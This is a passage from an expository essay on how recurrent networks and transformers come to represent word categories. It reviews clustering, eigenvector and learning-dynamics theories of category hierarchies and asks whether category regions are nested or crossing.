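Servan-Schreiber and colleagues had trained networks on the grammar that Kolen used, so their tree shows what training can add. In *Graded State Machines* (1991), they reported that a network with three hidden units learned to tell grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones. It accepted all 20,000 grammatical strings and correctly classified all 130,000 random strings, of which only 260 were grammatical.

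The tree of the trained network's states followed the nodes of the grammar. One large cluster held the states that only the end of the string could follow, whether the last letter was V or S. Within it, the states divided by path, so strings ending in VV, PS and SXS had separate branches. In Kolen's random network, the states divided first by last letter, and strings at the same node were scattered. The networks differ in size and the comparison wasn't controlled, but the difference is the kind we would expect from training. Contraction groups histories with the same ending, whereas the trained network grouped histories with different final letters because they allowed the same continuation.

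The clusters matched the nodes less closely in a larger network. A network with 15 hidden units, trained on the same task, was still a perfect recogniser, but its states for nodes 1, 2 and 3 split into separate clusters according to the preceding letter. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues called the close match between clusters and nodes the exception rather than the rule. The three-unit network had too few units to keep a separate pattern for each way of reaching a node. Elman's network had far more hidden units than words, so a shortage of units can hardly explain any merging of words into categories there.

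The leftover traces of the path can become useful when the task depends on them. In another experiment, the training strings were at most eight letters long, so the possible next letters depended partly on how many had come before. After *tssxxv* the 15-unit network predicted P or V, but after *tsssxxv*, which has one more *s*, it predicted only V. Both strings lead to the same node. An untrained network's fading memory would also contain the difference between them in some form, and training had made use of it.

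Training is more clearly responsible for the clusters when a task requires the network to preserve a distinction indefinitely. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) examined networks that had learned several tasks of this general kind. The networks reached 100 per cent accuracy, and their hidden units were almost entirely on or off, forming compact clusters that could serve as the states of a finite machine. One task was the third Tomita language, in which an odd run of 1s must never come before an odd run of 0s. Once a string has broken this rule, nothing later can repair it, so the network must remember the violation however long the string continues. A contracting network would gradually lose this information, because a valid and an invalid string with the same long ending would arrive at almost the same state.

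The largest test of whether clusters match true states is by Muškardin and colleagues, who trained 1,950 networks of several recurrent designs on 74 artificial languages. Of these, 59 were regular, meaning that a finite machine can recognise them. The other 15 were context-free and needed a stack, a memory that can grow without limit, as matching nested brackets does. When k-means used eight times as many clusters as there were true states, the clusters matched the states perfectly in 58 per cent of the sufficiently accurate networks for regular languages, but in at most 16 of the 600 for context-free ones.

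The gap remained when the measure allowed for partial success. Muškardin and colleagues scored the ambiguity of each cluster from 0, if all its members came from one true state, to 1, if they were spread evenly over all of them. With the same k-means setting, the average was 0.018 for regular languages and about 0.24 for context-free ones. A stack has too many possible contents for each to have its own cluster, so they tried three simpler definitions of a true state: the machine's location alone, its location with the height of the stack, and its location with the top symbol. The choice of definition hardly changed the scores. Even logistic regression, trained on the correct states, identified them perfectly in at most 43 of the 600 networks.

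For regular languages, more accurate networks had less ambiguous clusters (the correlation between accuracy and ambiguity was −0.80). This suggests that learning matters, because contraction would produce clusters in accurate and inaccurate networks alike. But the correlation could also arise because some languages are harder both to learn and to cluster. For context-free languages the correlation was −0.01, although every network was more than 80 per cent accurate. A network can therefore predict well without having a neat cluster for each state of the grammar.

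Muškardin and colleagues expected natural language to be even worse, but they had no correct machine for English to test this against. Their result counts against reading a complete grammar from clusters more than it counts against a claim about nouns and verbs, because a noun region may contain any number of different grammatical states as long as it contains no verbs.

### Comparisons that would separate the two

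Comparing a trained network with an untrained one is informative only if the comparison measures something that recurrence alone doesn't produce. *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (2025) found more distinct states in a trained recurrent network than in an untrained one, which suggests that training created new distinctions between contexts. But the number of states doesn't show whether those distinctions follow categories.

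The most direct test would compare the network's states for different words that follow the same history. In Elman's language, *dog*, *cat* and *bread* can all follow *lion eat*. The earlier words contribute the same W h to all three states, so the states can differ only through the input connections U. With random input connections, *dog* should be about as far from *cat* as from *bread*. If *dog* and *cat* were reliably closer after training, and the same held for other pairs and histories, neither averaging nor shared context could explain it.

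One could also change an earlier word and keep the last one fixed. *Woman eat*, *girl eat* and *lion eat* are all possible, but only *lion eat* can be followed by a word for a person. In an untrained network, the first word's effect on the state after *eat* has no systematic relation to the word's category. If training has taught the network to remember categories, replacing *woman* with *girl* should change that state less than replacing *woman* with *lion* does.

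Both tests should use many untrained networks, because the balance between input and recurrent weights affects which groups appear. Training usually makes weights larger, so a newly initialized network is not always a fair comparison. Shuffling the trained weights within each weight matrix would give a control that has the same weight sizes but none of what the network had learned.

Echo state networks provide another way to separate the effects of training and recurrence, because their recurrent connections stay random and normally only their output connections are trained. According to Frank and Jacobsson (2010), some studies found that these networks predicted the next word at least as well as simple recurrent networks, while others found that they generalised poorly. Fitting the input connections to the training sentences improved generalisation. This makes sense if random recurrence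 is a good enough memory for recent words, but similarities between words have to come from the input connections.

In *Organization of the state space of a simple recurrent network*, Čerňanský, Beňušková and Makula (2007) report the published experiment closest to the comparison needed for Elman's tree. They trained Elman's architecture to predict the next word in languages with recursive sentences, and used Tiňo and colleagues' counting method to examine its clusters before and after training. Before training, the clusters corresponded roughly to the contexts of a variable-length Markov model over individual words. After training, predictions still depended on recent history, but the model that matched them now used word categories and their grammatical subcategories.

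On this evidence, recurrence groups states by recent history, and training makes histories equivalent when their words belong to the same categories. In an untrained network, contraction gives no reason for the states after *boy chase dog* and *girl chase cat* to be close, because the sequences end in different words. Once a network has learned the categories, the two sequences match category by category and their states can end in the same region. Čerňanský and colleagues limited their conclusion to shallow recursion, of about the depth that people can handle. Elman's sentences had no recursion, so this limit doesn't exclude them, and a similar reorganisation is a plausible explanation for the categories in his tree.

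## Why would predicting words produce a category tree?

Čerňanský and colleagues found that training groups histories by word category, and the prediction task plausibly explains why. If two histories allow the same next words with the same probabilities, the connections V should produce the same output for both, and the network can achieve this by putting their states in the same region.

Training adjusts the network one word at a time, gradually bringing together the states for words that precede the same words. Suppose Elman's network reads *woman* and the next word is *eat*. The correction strengthens the output for *eat* by changing both V and the input connections, U. The change to U makes *woman* move the state further in a direction that V turns into a prediction of *eat*. Later sentences do the same for *think*, *smash* and *chase*. *Girl* precedes the same verbs equally often, so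 its connections receive nearly the same corrections. The two words start with different random connections, but their shared changes can grow until they outweigh that difference. *Dog* also precedes *eat* and *chase*, but never *think*, so it receives only some of the same corrections and ends up further from *woman* and *girl*.

Elman's templates show how predicting words could produce a hierarchy. As subjects, humans can take six classes of verb, animals three and inanimate objects one. Humans and animals share three of the six classes that either can take, animals and inanimate objects share one of three, and humans and inanimate objects share one of six. If nouns that share more verbs end up closer together, humans and animals should join first and inanimate objects later, as they do in Elman's tree.

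The large animals (*dragon*, *monster* and *lion*) also fit if the templates are read as placing them in both the aggressor class and the animal class. They then share three of four verb classes with the small animals and four of six with humans, which matches the order in which the groups join in the tree. If they belong only to the aggressor class, they share more with humans (two of six) than with the other animals (one of four).

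This count leaves out how often each verb class occurs and what came before the noun. To include frequency, multiply each class's probability after one noun by its probability after the other, take the square root, and add up the results for all classes. The total is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no classes in common. If all the templates are equally likely, it is 0.76 for humans and animals, 0.71 for animals and objects, and 0.53 for humans and objects. The order is the same, but animals are now almost as close to objects as to humans. Half of the animals' templates use verbs such as *move*, from the only class that objects can take.

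Preceding context matters more. Every noun in the count is assumed to be a subject, but in *lion eat man* the next word begins a new sentence, just as it does after *girl eat bread*. The pressure acts on states rather than words, so it pulls the state after this *man* towards the state after *bread* and away from the state after *man* in *man think*.

Separating foods from breakable objects would also barely improve next-word prediction, since both nearly always end their sentences. Their separate branches in Elman's tree probably come from traces of the preceding verbs, such as *eat* and *smash*. The task doesn't force the network to erase these traces, because V connects 150 hidden units to 31 outputs, so at least 119 dimensions of activation space have no effect on the immediate prediction.

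Words that follow similar contexts also end up close together, but in a different part of the network. Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, proved this for models that give each word an output vector (a row of V) and make the word's probability proportional to the exponential of that vector's dot product with the current state. If such a model predicts accurately, the distance between two words' output vectors reflects how much the contexts before them differ. Wang measures that difference by the Hellinger distance, whose square is 1 minus the kind of overlap calculated above. The guarantee is weaker for rare words and less accurate models. In a simulation with 16 groups of words, the two distances had a rank correlation of 0.79 across all 120 pairs of groups.

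By this theorem, *bread* and *cookie* should have similar output vectors because both follow *eat*. The network's states after reading them, which are what Elman's tree shows, should be similar because the same words come next.

### From similarities to splits

Tree-like similarities can be broken down into splits, from broad to fine. Suppose *cat*, *dog*, *book* and *rock* each have a similarity of 1 to themselves, 0.6 to the other member of their category and 0.2 to each word in the other category. These numbers form a four-by-four table. An eigenvector of the table is a list of weights, one for each word, that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the table. Its eigenvalue is the factor by which the table scales those weights.

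| Weights on *cat, dog, book, rock* | Eigenvalue | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.0 | none |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1.2 | animals and objects |
| 1, −1, 0, 0 | 0.4 | *cat* and *dog* |
| 0, 0, 1, −1 | 0.4 | *book* and *rock* |

For example, multiplying the row for *cat* by the second list gives 1 + 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.2. The broad split has a larger eigenvalue than the fine ones because every word contributes to the split and the similarities within each category add to its eigenvalue.

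The eigenvectors also give positions for the words. Scaling each eigenvector to length 1 and multiplying it by the square root of its eigenvalue gives one coordinate for every word. This puts *cat* at (0.71, 0.55, 0.45, 0) and *dog* at (0.71, 0.55, −0.45, 0), while *book* and *rock* are at (0.71, −0.55, 0, ±0.45). The dot products between these points equal the original similarities.

This arrangement satisfies all three versions of the nested-regions claim. Words in the same category are 0.89 apart and words in different categories are 1.26 apart, so the distances form a perfect tree. Flat boundaries separate the categories at both levels. The step from the average of the two animals to *cat* is also at right angles to that average, although this would be true of any two vectors of equal length. With only two coordinates, the best approximation would keep the two largest eigenvalues, which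 would put *cat* and *dog* on the same point but keep animals and objects apart.

### A taxonomy in word counts

Nava and Wyart extended this reasoning from four words to whole taxonomies. They started from WordNet, a database that links English nouns to broader ones, such as *owl* to *bird* and *bird* to *animal*. They measured how strongly two words i and j are associated by

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

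where P_ij is the probability of finding the two words near each other in text and P_i P_j is what it would be if they occurred independently. The measure is zero when the words occur together only as often as chance predicts.

The theory assumes that the association between two words in M depends only on their distance in the taxonomy, counted in links, apart from fluctuations that the theory ignores. It also assumes that the association is positive and falls as the distance grows. In English Wikipedia, the average association did fall with distance d, roughly as 1.967 × e^(−1.235d), so each further link divides it by about 3.4. The theory derives the geometry from the fact that related words occur together more often in text, but does not explain that fact.

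The theorems apply to a perfect binary tree, in which every category above the lowest level has two children and all branches have the same depth. By the first theorem, the eigenvectors of M can be chosen so that each one either gives the same weight to all words at the same level or contrasts the two branches below a single category and is zero everywhere else.

The proof uses symmetry. Suppose a list of weights contrasts birds with fish. Every word on the bird side has a counterpart on the fish side at the same distance from *oak* and with the opposite weight, so their contributions to *oak* cancel. Multiplying the list by M therefore leaves *oak* at zero and still gives a contrast between birds and fish.

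The second theorem orders the splits by eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue belongs to an eigenvector whose weights are all positive, so it doesn't separate any branches. Among the contrasts, the largest eigenvalue for a taller subtree is at least as large as the one for a shorter subtree. This is because the shorter subtree's matrix is a corner block of the taller subtree's matrix, and removing rows and their matching columns from a symmetric matrix can't raise its largest eigenvalue.

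For example, a seven-word tree could have *organism* at the top, *plant* and *animal* below it, and *flower*, *tree*, *bird* and *fish* at the bottom. With the curve fitted to Wikipedia, the split between plants and animals has an eigenvalue of 2.71, and the two finer splits each have an eigenvalue of 1.80.

Nava and Wyart tested the prediction on word2vec, a method that gives each word a single fixed vector based on the words that occur near it. They built the vectors from the leading eigenvectors of M rather than by the usual training. Earlier work had shown that this approximates the result of training. Their vocabulary had 11,735 words, each matched to one WordNet sense. From these words they sampled perfect binary trees of 15 words, up to 5,000 for each top category, and measured how much the vectors' leading directions overlapped with those the theory predicted.

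They compared whole sets of directions because splits at the same level can have equal eigenvalues, as the last two do in the four-word example. Any mixture of two eigenvectors with the same eigenvalue is also an eigenvector, so small fluctuations in the data can rotate one into the other.

The overlap was consistently higher than in a control that shuffled the words across the vocabulary. It was also higher than in a control that shuffled only the 15 words within each tree, which is stricter because it keeps the same vectors and changes only their positions in the tree. Only 21 top categories had enough descendants for a 15-word tree, but 144 had enough for a seven-word tree, and the result held for most of those. The same pattern appeared in the output vectors of Gemma, a transformer.

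This is good evidence that word counts alone can produce a hierarchy, but the sampling favoured the theory. Real branches of WordNet are irregular. Nava and Wyart acknowledge that the exact theorems don't hold for irregular trees, which they treat as perturbed versions of the symmetric case.

The theory assumes that related words occur near each other, as they do in Wikipedia. But in Elman's language, *bread* and *cookie* never occur in the same sentence, because no template includes two foods. They are alike because they occur in the same positions. The algebra still applies, because it works for any similarity that falls with distance in a tree, including similarity in which words come next.

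### Why broad distinctions come first

A large eigenvalue can also make a distinction quick to learn. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, showed this for networks that learn the properties of things, such as that a canary can fly. Their network has one hidden layer between the items and their properties, and its units are linear, meaning they only add up their weighted inputs. If the starting weights are small and random, and the inputs don't resemble each other, the network's course of learning can be calculated exactly.

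The correlations between items and properties break down into separate distinctions, much like the eigenvectors above. Each has a strength s, called its singular value. If a is how much of that distinction the network has learned, then

da/dt = (2/τ) a (s − a)

where τ depends on the learning rate. Growth is slow at first because a is small, then fast, then slow again as a approaches s. The factor a appears because each layer's weights change in proportion to the other layer's weights. To grow from a tiny value ε to within ε of s takes about (τ/s) ln(s/ε), so a distinction twice as strong takes roughly half as long. A network with no hidden layer lacks the factor a, and its learning time, τ ln(s/ε), hardly depends on the strength.

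Saxe and colleagues' example has a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Suppose that all four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own. If this table of items and properties serves as the correlations and learning starts from 0.001, the learning times in units of τ are:

| Distinction | Strength | With hidden layer | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 2.65 | 3.0 | 7.9 |
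| Animals and plants | 1.73 | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| Canary and salmon, or oak and rose | 1.00 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

The network with a hidden layer therefore learns to distinguish animals from plants some time before it learns to distinguish a canary from a salmon. Its prediction that a salmon can fly rises during this period, then falls as it learns the finer distinction. Saxe and colleagues proved that a network without a hidden layer never makes this temporary error. They also generated properties that passed down an evolutionary tree with occasional mutations, and showed that broader branches then have larger singular values.

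But the order depends on the data. If the members of a category are so unlike each other that their similarity is negative, the finer distinction can be stronger, and the network learns it sooner. A network can also fail to learn a category that has too few members or shared properties to stand out from noise.

*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, by Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), brings this analysis closer to language models. It uses a table with a row for each word and a column for each context, puts a 1 wherever the word follows that context at least once in the training text, and then subtracts each column's average. After long training, the vectors for contexts and for output words approximately follow the leading singular directions of the resulting table. Since a context's vector is the state from which the model predicts, this result applies more directly to Elman's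 hidden states than the word2vec result does.

The table records only whether a word can follow a context, not how often. The model can represent the frequencies of possible words with finite differences in score, but to bring the probability of an impossible word towards zero, it must keep widening the gap between that word's score and those of the possible words. After enough training, the largest differences in score are therefore between possible and impossible words. This gives some support to counting shared verb classes in Elman's templates without their frequencies, although his six passes through the training data were probably too few to reach that point.

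Zhao and Thrampoulidis proved that larger singular values are learned first, but their proof covers only squared error, not the loss that language models normally use. They observed the same order in a two-layer transformer trained on sentences such as *the organism that grows roots is*, followed by the name of a suitable plant. The model separated animals from plants by the 20th pass through the data and learned finer groups, such as things that live in water, between the 40th and the 200th.

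The results for ordinary text were less tidy. In tables built from children's stories and Wikipedia articles, single directions often had no clear meaning. Recognisable groups, such as past-tense verbs or months, appeared only when Zhao and Thrampoulidis combined five to seven directions.

The shared-successor explanation also has a limit. Most long contexts occur only once in the training text, so each has only one next word, and two contexts with similar meanings may not share it. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, studied this case with artificial languages in which every input had one correct answer. In the simplest language, an input such as *dark red, small circle*, with an identifying number, always led to the label *red circle*. Nothing in the labels made *red circle* closer to *red square* than to *blue star*.

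After about 30 passes through the training data, small transformers had arranged their states by shared colour and shape, in some cases almost perfectly. By 10,000 passes, the larger models had moved towards spacing all the labels equally far apart. The early structure must have come from the inputs, since red circles and red squares share words such as *dark red*. Zhao and colleagues caution that language models don't usually see the same text thousands of times, so it isn't clear whether their categories would fade too. Elman's network did not depend on this early phase, because the same short contexts constantly recurred with different next words.

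### Learning a three-level grammar

A more direct test of the order of learning uses a language with a known category tree. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, created one with four main categories, M, N, P and Q, which have 40 words each and always occur in that order. They divided N, P and Q into halves, and the halves of P and Q into quarters of ten words. Each half of N can precede only the matching half of P, and each quarter of P only the matching quarter of Q. They added an extra word at the start or end of each string so that the categories' positions would vary.

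The models were transformers with one layer and only four numbers in each word's vector. In one of them, the vectors for P and Q words had separated into the two main categories by step 24,000 of training, and each category had split into halves by step 69,000 and quarters by step 134,000. An alternative theory, based on how children seem to learn some constructions, predicts that small groups form first and broader ones later.

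Wang and colleagues then trained 100 models and measured the probability each gave to the correct main category, half and quarter of Q in strings it had not seen. The probabilities rose in that order. The order partly follows from arithmetic, since a category is always at least as probable as any of its subcategories.

The errors are better evidence. At step 15,000, one model was given a context that only one quarter of Q can follow. Its 40 most likely next words were exactly the 40 words of Q, with the four quarters mixed together. Thirty of those words had never followed that context in training, but neither had any N or P words, and the model ranked all of those lower. Its mistakes stayed inside the parent category, as does the mistake of saying that a salmon can fly. Models also learned broad categories before fine ones in six arrangements of the categories, with ten models for each,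 though using vectors of only four numbers may have favoured broad groups at first.

### Memory and use

None of these theories explains how a recurrent network forms its states. Nava and Wyart's theory gives each word one fixed vector, and Zhao and Thrampoulidis assume that the vector for each context can be chosen freely. In a recurrent network, the same connections compute every state from the one before it, and each state must keep information for later predictions. In Elman's language, for example, the state after *woman eat* must stay distinct from the state after *lion eat*. Contraction shrinks the difference between these states, and none of the theorems determines how training balances contraction against the need to keep them distinct.

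Similar structure also appears in recurrent networks that the theories don't cover. Huebner and Willits trained Elman's architecture, a later recurrent design called the LSTM, and a version of word2vec on their corpus of speech to children, and all three learned semantic relationships among 720 test words. This suggests that much of the structure comes from word statistics that all three can learn, but it doesn't show that they learn it in the same way.

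A network may also learn a category tree from word statistics without using the hierarchy to make predictions. Directions for broad categories can affect predictions. In Zhao and Thrampoulidis's account, contexts and output words share the same directions, so moving a state towards the animal side makes animal words more likely as a group. But this uses only one category, not the relation between a category and its parent. In Saxe and colleagues' linear network, the output is a sum of separate contributions. Deleting the distinction between animals and plants would leave the difference between canary and salmon unchanged, because the network doesn't have to classify something as an animal before identifying which animal it is.

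Nava and Wyart make a similar argument about the right angles that Park and colleagues found between parent and child categories. Park and colleagues had argued that the right angles exist because steering cleanly between kinds of animal requires them. Nava and Wyart built artificial word vectors from their fitted curve alone, with no language model, and the angles were again close to 90 degrees. When they paired each child with a random parent, the angles were clearly different. The same geometry can therefore arise without a mechanism for handling hierarchies.

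## Are the regions nested, or do they cross?

Nava and Wyart's theory starts from a taxonomy in which every category has a single parent, but many properties of words don't fit into one tree. A noun can be animate or inanimate and also singular or plural, and neither distinction subdivides the other. A network could encode both as crossing regions, with animate plurals where the animate and plural regions overlap, but hierarchical clustering would still show the categories as branches of a tree.

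### How a tree hides a shared axis

Suppose the average states for four groups of nouns are at (2, 1) for large animates, (2, 0) for small animates, (0, 1) for large inanimates and (0, 0) for small inanimates. Animacy separates the groups by 2, and size separates them by 1. Single-linkage clustering joins the two animate groups and the two inanimate groups, each at a distance of 1, and then joins the two pairs at a distance of 2. The resulting tree splits by animacy at the top and by size within each branch.

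Yet all four groups share one axis for animacy and another for size. A cut at 0.5 on the second coordinate separates large things from small ones on both branches. Animacy is at the top only because its separation is larger. If the size separation were 3 instead of 1, size would be at the top and animacy would appear twice below it.

In a strictly nested arrangement, each branch divides along its own axis. For example, the animates could be at (2, 0.5, 0) and (2, −0.5, 0), and the inanimates at (0, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0, −0.5). The second coordinate then separates only the animates by size, and the third only the inanimates. Average linkage defines the distance between two clusters as the average distance over all pairs with one member from each. It puts the top fork at 2.121 in this arrangement and 2.118 in the crossing one, and the other forks at 1 in both, so the printed trees would look identical.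 The cophenetic correlation also barely distinguishes the two arrangements. It is 1 for the nested one and 0.98 for the crossing one, which is higher than the 0.92 for the six nouns and verbs on a line.

Elman noted this limit in his footnote about large humans and large animals, and because of it he turned to principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the states vary most. He warned in a second footnote that the method's directions must be at right angles to each other, while the network's own dimensions of variation need not be.

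The two arrangements also differ in how many divisions a network has to learn. For k yes-or-no features, a full tree needs one division at the top, two at the next level, four below that, and so on, for a total of 2^k − 1. Crossing regions need only k. With four features, both arrangements distinguish 16 kinds of item, but the tree needs 15 divisions and the crossing regions need 4.

### Six states or five regions

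Two papers from the early 1990s made the case for crossing regions in small networks. Wiles and Bloesch, in *Operators and curried functions*, trained a simple recurrent network with five hidden units to compute AND, OR and XOR (which gives 1 when its two inputs differ). Each sequence began with a code for one of these functions, followed by a string of 0s and 1s. At each step the network had to apply the function to the current digit and its own previous output. It therefore had to remember which of the three functions to apply and which of two outputs it had last given, a total of six states.

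The network they analysed got every test sequence right, including some with 50 digits. Its hidden states formed six clusters. In a discriminant analysis, the function varied along the first direction and the output along the third. In *Intersecting regions*, Wiles and Ollila then reinterpreted the six clusters as the overlaps of five larger regions, three for the functions and two for the outputs.

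This is a clear illustration of crossing regions but fairly weak evidence that networks arrive at them on their own. During training, the network had five extra output units, called hints, whose targets specified the information it needed to keep. The discriminant analysis also started from the six correct states, although Wiles and Bloesch got similar results when they clustered the states first. And even if each feature has its own axis, the network's next state depends on the combination of the two. Reading a 1 reverses the output under XOR, sets it to 1 under OR and leaves it unchanged under AND.

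Five regions are also hardly simpler than six, so Wiles and Ollila tried a task with more combinations. Each scene had two locations, and each location either was empty or held an object with one of three shapes and one of three colours. This gives ten possibilities per location and 100 scenes. A non-recurrent network with 12 inputs, 20 hidden units and 12 outputs learned to reproduce every scene.

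Wiles and Ollila labelled the hidden states by colour and found ten clusters within four overlapping regions. Three of the regions held scenes with at least one red, blue or green object, and the fourth held scenes with at most one colour. A scene with one red and one blue object lay where the red and blue regions overlapped. When they labelled the same states by shape, they found another four overlapping regions, visible from a different angle in the same 20-dimensional space. Wiles and Ollila argued that giving each scene one of two background colours would double the number of scenes but add only two regions. The network could make room for them by dividing the space along an unused dimension.

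They were surprised to find separate regions for scenes with no objects, one object and two objects, since the task didn't require counting. They suggested that 20 hidden units left room for unnecessary information, and the separation disappeared in a second network with only eight.

The input coding alone could produce these regions. The inputs marked the presence of each colour and shape at each location, so the number of objects is the sum of the colour inputs. The input for red at a given location also makes the same contribution in every scene with a red object there, whatever the connection strengths. A network with random weights might therefore show many of the same overlapping regions, but Wiles and Ollila reported no untrained control. Elman's local codes avoid this problem because they don't mark which words share a feature.

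### Crossing features in Elman's network

Elman's first experiment shows signs of crossing regions. The clustering tree's branches for *boy* and *girl* were similar. In each, tokens from the start of a sentence grouped together, with some exceptions, and so did tokens from the end. Elman concluded that two occurrences of *John* would have the same spatial relationship as two matching occurrences of *Mary*. In 1995 he added that the same dimension separated subject tokens from object tokens for all nouns. If so, "subject" is a region that cuts across the regions for individual nouns, and the tree shows it as a separate split within each noun's branch.

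He presented this as a finding from the tree, but according to his own footnote, the tree can't show it. The claim is probably close to true, but for a reason that has little to do with learning. Before squashing, a difference between two previous states changes the state after *boy* and the state after *girl* in the same way, through W. So in any simple recurrent network, trained or untrained, the current word and its context vary along shared axes, apart from the distortion from squashing.

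Shared axes for properties of the words themselves would be more informative, since random input connections wouldn't produce them. Elman's grammar has some such properties because its word classes overlap. *Break* is in one class with *move* and in another with *smash*, while *see* is in one class with *chase* and in another with *smell*. A tree can't place *break* in two separate small branches. Elman's tree puts it beside *smash* and well away from *move*, so some of the disorder among the verbs may come from the tree format rather than from poor learning.

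The nouns have a crossing property too. Humans and large animals can smash things but small animals can't, so the group of nouns for things that can smash includes the humans and only part of the non-human animal branch. Because the language has no humans who can't smash things, one of the four combinations is missing, and it is hard to tell whether the network represents smashing along a shared axis or just keeps three groups apart.

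Elman's 1995 chapter also describes a later network whose language had singular and plural nouns and verbs. Each form had its own local code, so the network would have to learn any shared axis for number. Its states for *boys hear boys* and *boy hears boy* differed along the second principal component until it had processed the verb. After that, the subject's number no longer affected the predictions. This shows a direction for number in one pair of sentences, but does not show that other nouns use the same direction.

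### Training in one category and testing in another

To distinguish the two arrangements, an analyst can train a classifier to separate large from small among the animates, then apply it unchanged to the inanimates. In the crossing example, the classifier learns the cut at 0.5 and sorts the inanimates correctly. In the nested example, it learns to use the second coordinate, which is zero for all the inanimates, so it can't separate the large ones from the small ones. Training one classifier on both categories would not distinguish the arrangements, because in the nested example the sum of the second and third coordinates separates large from small in both categories, even though the categories don't share a size axis.

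Success with one pair of categories is weak evidence, because even unrelated size axes will be less than 90 degrees apart about half the time. When the states have little noise, an angle slightly below 90 degrees can be enough to put most of the test items in the correct order. The analyst therefore needs to test many pairs and report the angle between the axes as well as the accuracy. For comparison, the cosine between two unrelated directions in a network with 150 hidden units is typically about 0.08 above or below zero.

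Failing the test doesn't show that the regions are nested, because four groups at random positions would usually fail it too.

In *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024) applied this kind of test to recordings from two monkeys. The monkeys had learned to repeat or switch their previous choice according to a visual cue, and they performed equally well. While the cue was visible, a classifier could identify the rule (repeat or switch) from the first monkey's neurons, but its accuracy fell to chance on conditions left out of its training. A classifier for the cue's shape did generalise to such conditions. In the second monkey, the rule classifier generalised but the shape classifier didn't.

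Among recurrent networks trained to the same accuracy on this task, those that learned quickly resembled the first monkey, and those that learned slowly resembled the second. Good performance therefore doesn't show which features have shared axes, and a result from a single training run, such as Elman's, may not hold in another run.

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, found conditions that reliably produce shared axes. Their recurrent networks received noisy, scrambled measurements of a point in a square and had to report which side of each of several lines the point was on. After training, they fitted a linear decoder to recover the point's coordinates from the hidden state, using examples from only three quadrants of the square. In the fourth quadrant, the decoder's median r² (the share of variation it accounted for) was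 0.96, compared with 0.97 for a decoder fitted to all four. The network had trained on the whole square, so this result concerns how its states are arranged, not how it behaves on new inputs.

According to Vafidis and colleagues, an accurate answer encodes a point's distance from a line. When measurements are noisy, a point close to the line gets a probability near one half, and a point far from it gets a probability near 0 or 1. In two dimensions, the distances from two lines that aren't parallel determine the point's position, so a network that gives accurate probabilities must encode both coordinates. Without noise, the correct answers are all 0 or 1, so they don't encode distance. Vafidis and colleagues proved that this guarantee requires at least as many questions as features. In the recurrent networks, the angle between the two features' axes also approached 90 degrees as the number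 of questions grew.

Next-word prediction resembles this task because each output unit makes a prediction from the same state. But Elman's categories are discrete, and his network had no separate targets for features such as animacy, so the proof doesn't directly apply.

Some evidence also suggests that recurrent networks can use shared axes. In *Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons*, Riveland and Pouget (2024) trained recurrent networks on 45 tasks and tested them on five others. In their simplest model, every task had an unrelated input code, and the network scored 39 per cent on its first attempts at new tasks. The score rose to 60 per cent when they built the code for a new task from familiar ones. For example, to build the code for choosing the weaker stimulus on one sensory channel, they took the code for choosing the weaker stimulus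 on another channel, subtracted the code for choosing the stronger one on that other channel, and added the code for choosing the stronger one on the first. This should work only if the change from "stronger" to "weaker" has a similar effect on both channels.

A grammatical property that crosses categories may still have a separate axis in each. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) studied number in BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words. One linear classifier could read number from nouns and verbs together almost perfectly. But when Lasri and colleagues erased the directions that carried number and checked whether BERT still chose the right verb form, they found that BERT relied on different subspaces for nouns and verbs. Although number applies to both parts of speech in English, BERT encoded it more like the nested example, with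 an axis for each branch.

Grammatical number may not have two matching regions, one for singular and one for plural. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, found features for plural nouns in a small transformer. Removing these features from plural subjects made the model produce singular verbs. Removing the corresponding singular features had less effect, which suggests that the model marks plurals and treats singular as the default.

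### When training has to find the features

The scene network received its features in the input, so a stronger demonstration would hide them. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) hid them by running five independent random processes side by side. At each step, every process produced a symbol, and the combination of five symbols was replaced with a single code. There were 432 possible combinations, and their codes were arbitrary, so the symbols could not be read from the code itself.

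To predict well, a network needs to track what the past reveals about the state of each process, which takes two numbers per process. If it tracks the five processes separately, its hidden states should vary in 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions. Representing all the combinations together would take 3^5 − 1 = 242 dimensions. The first option corresponds roughly to crossing regions, and the second to a separate region for every combination.

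Plain recurrent networks came much closer to the first option. With 32 hidden units, about ten dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the states. With 64 units, it took about 16, still far below the 136 or so that the combined representation would need. Even a recurrent network large enough to hold the combined representation didn't appear to use it. LSTMs used more dimensions even at the smaller size, and transformers stayed closest to ten. Shai and colleagues could also recover the state of every process from the recurrent networks with a linear map.

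This is good evidence that training on prediction can produce separate axes for features that the input codes don't mark. However, the processes were independent, unlike the features of words. Transformers gave the same result when each process depended on the ones before it in a chain, as long as the network could still update its estimate for each process separately after seeing the code. When random noise in the codes broke this condition, the transformers still found the ten-dimensional arrangement early in training, but at higher noise levels they later used more dimensions to predict better.

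### How both descriptions can hold

Crossing regions always contain nested ones. In the first example, the region for large animates lies inside the region for animates, separate from small animates and from everything inanimate, so the states meet the conditions for nested regions with animacy at the top of the tree. The region for large animates also lies inside the region for large things, so the states meet the same conditions with size at the top. Four crossing features can be arranged as levels in 24 orders. A clustering algorithm draws a tree that puts the widest separations first.

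So finding nested regions doesn't count against crossing ones. Crossing regions conflict only with the stricter claim that each branch divides along its own new directions, as in the orthogonal refinements Park and colleagues described in transformers.

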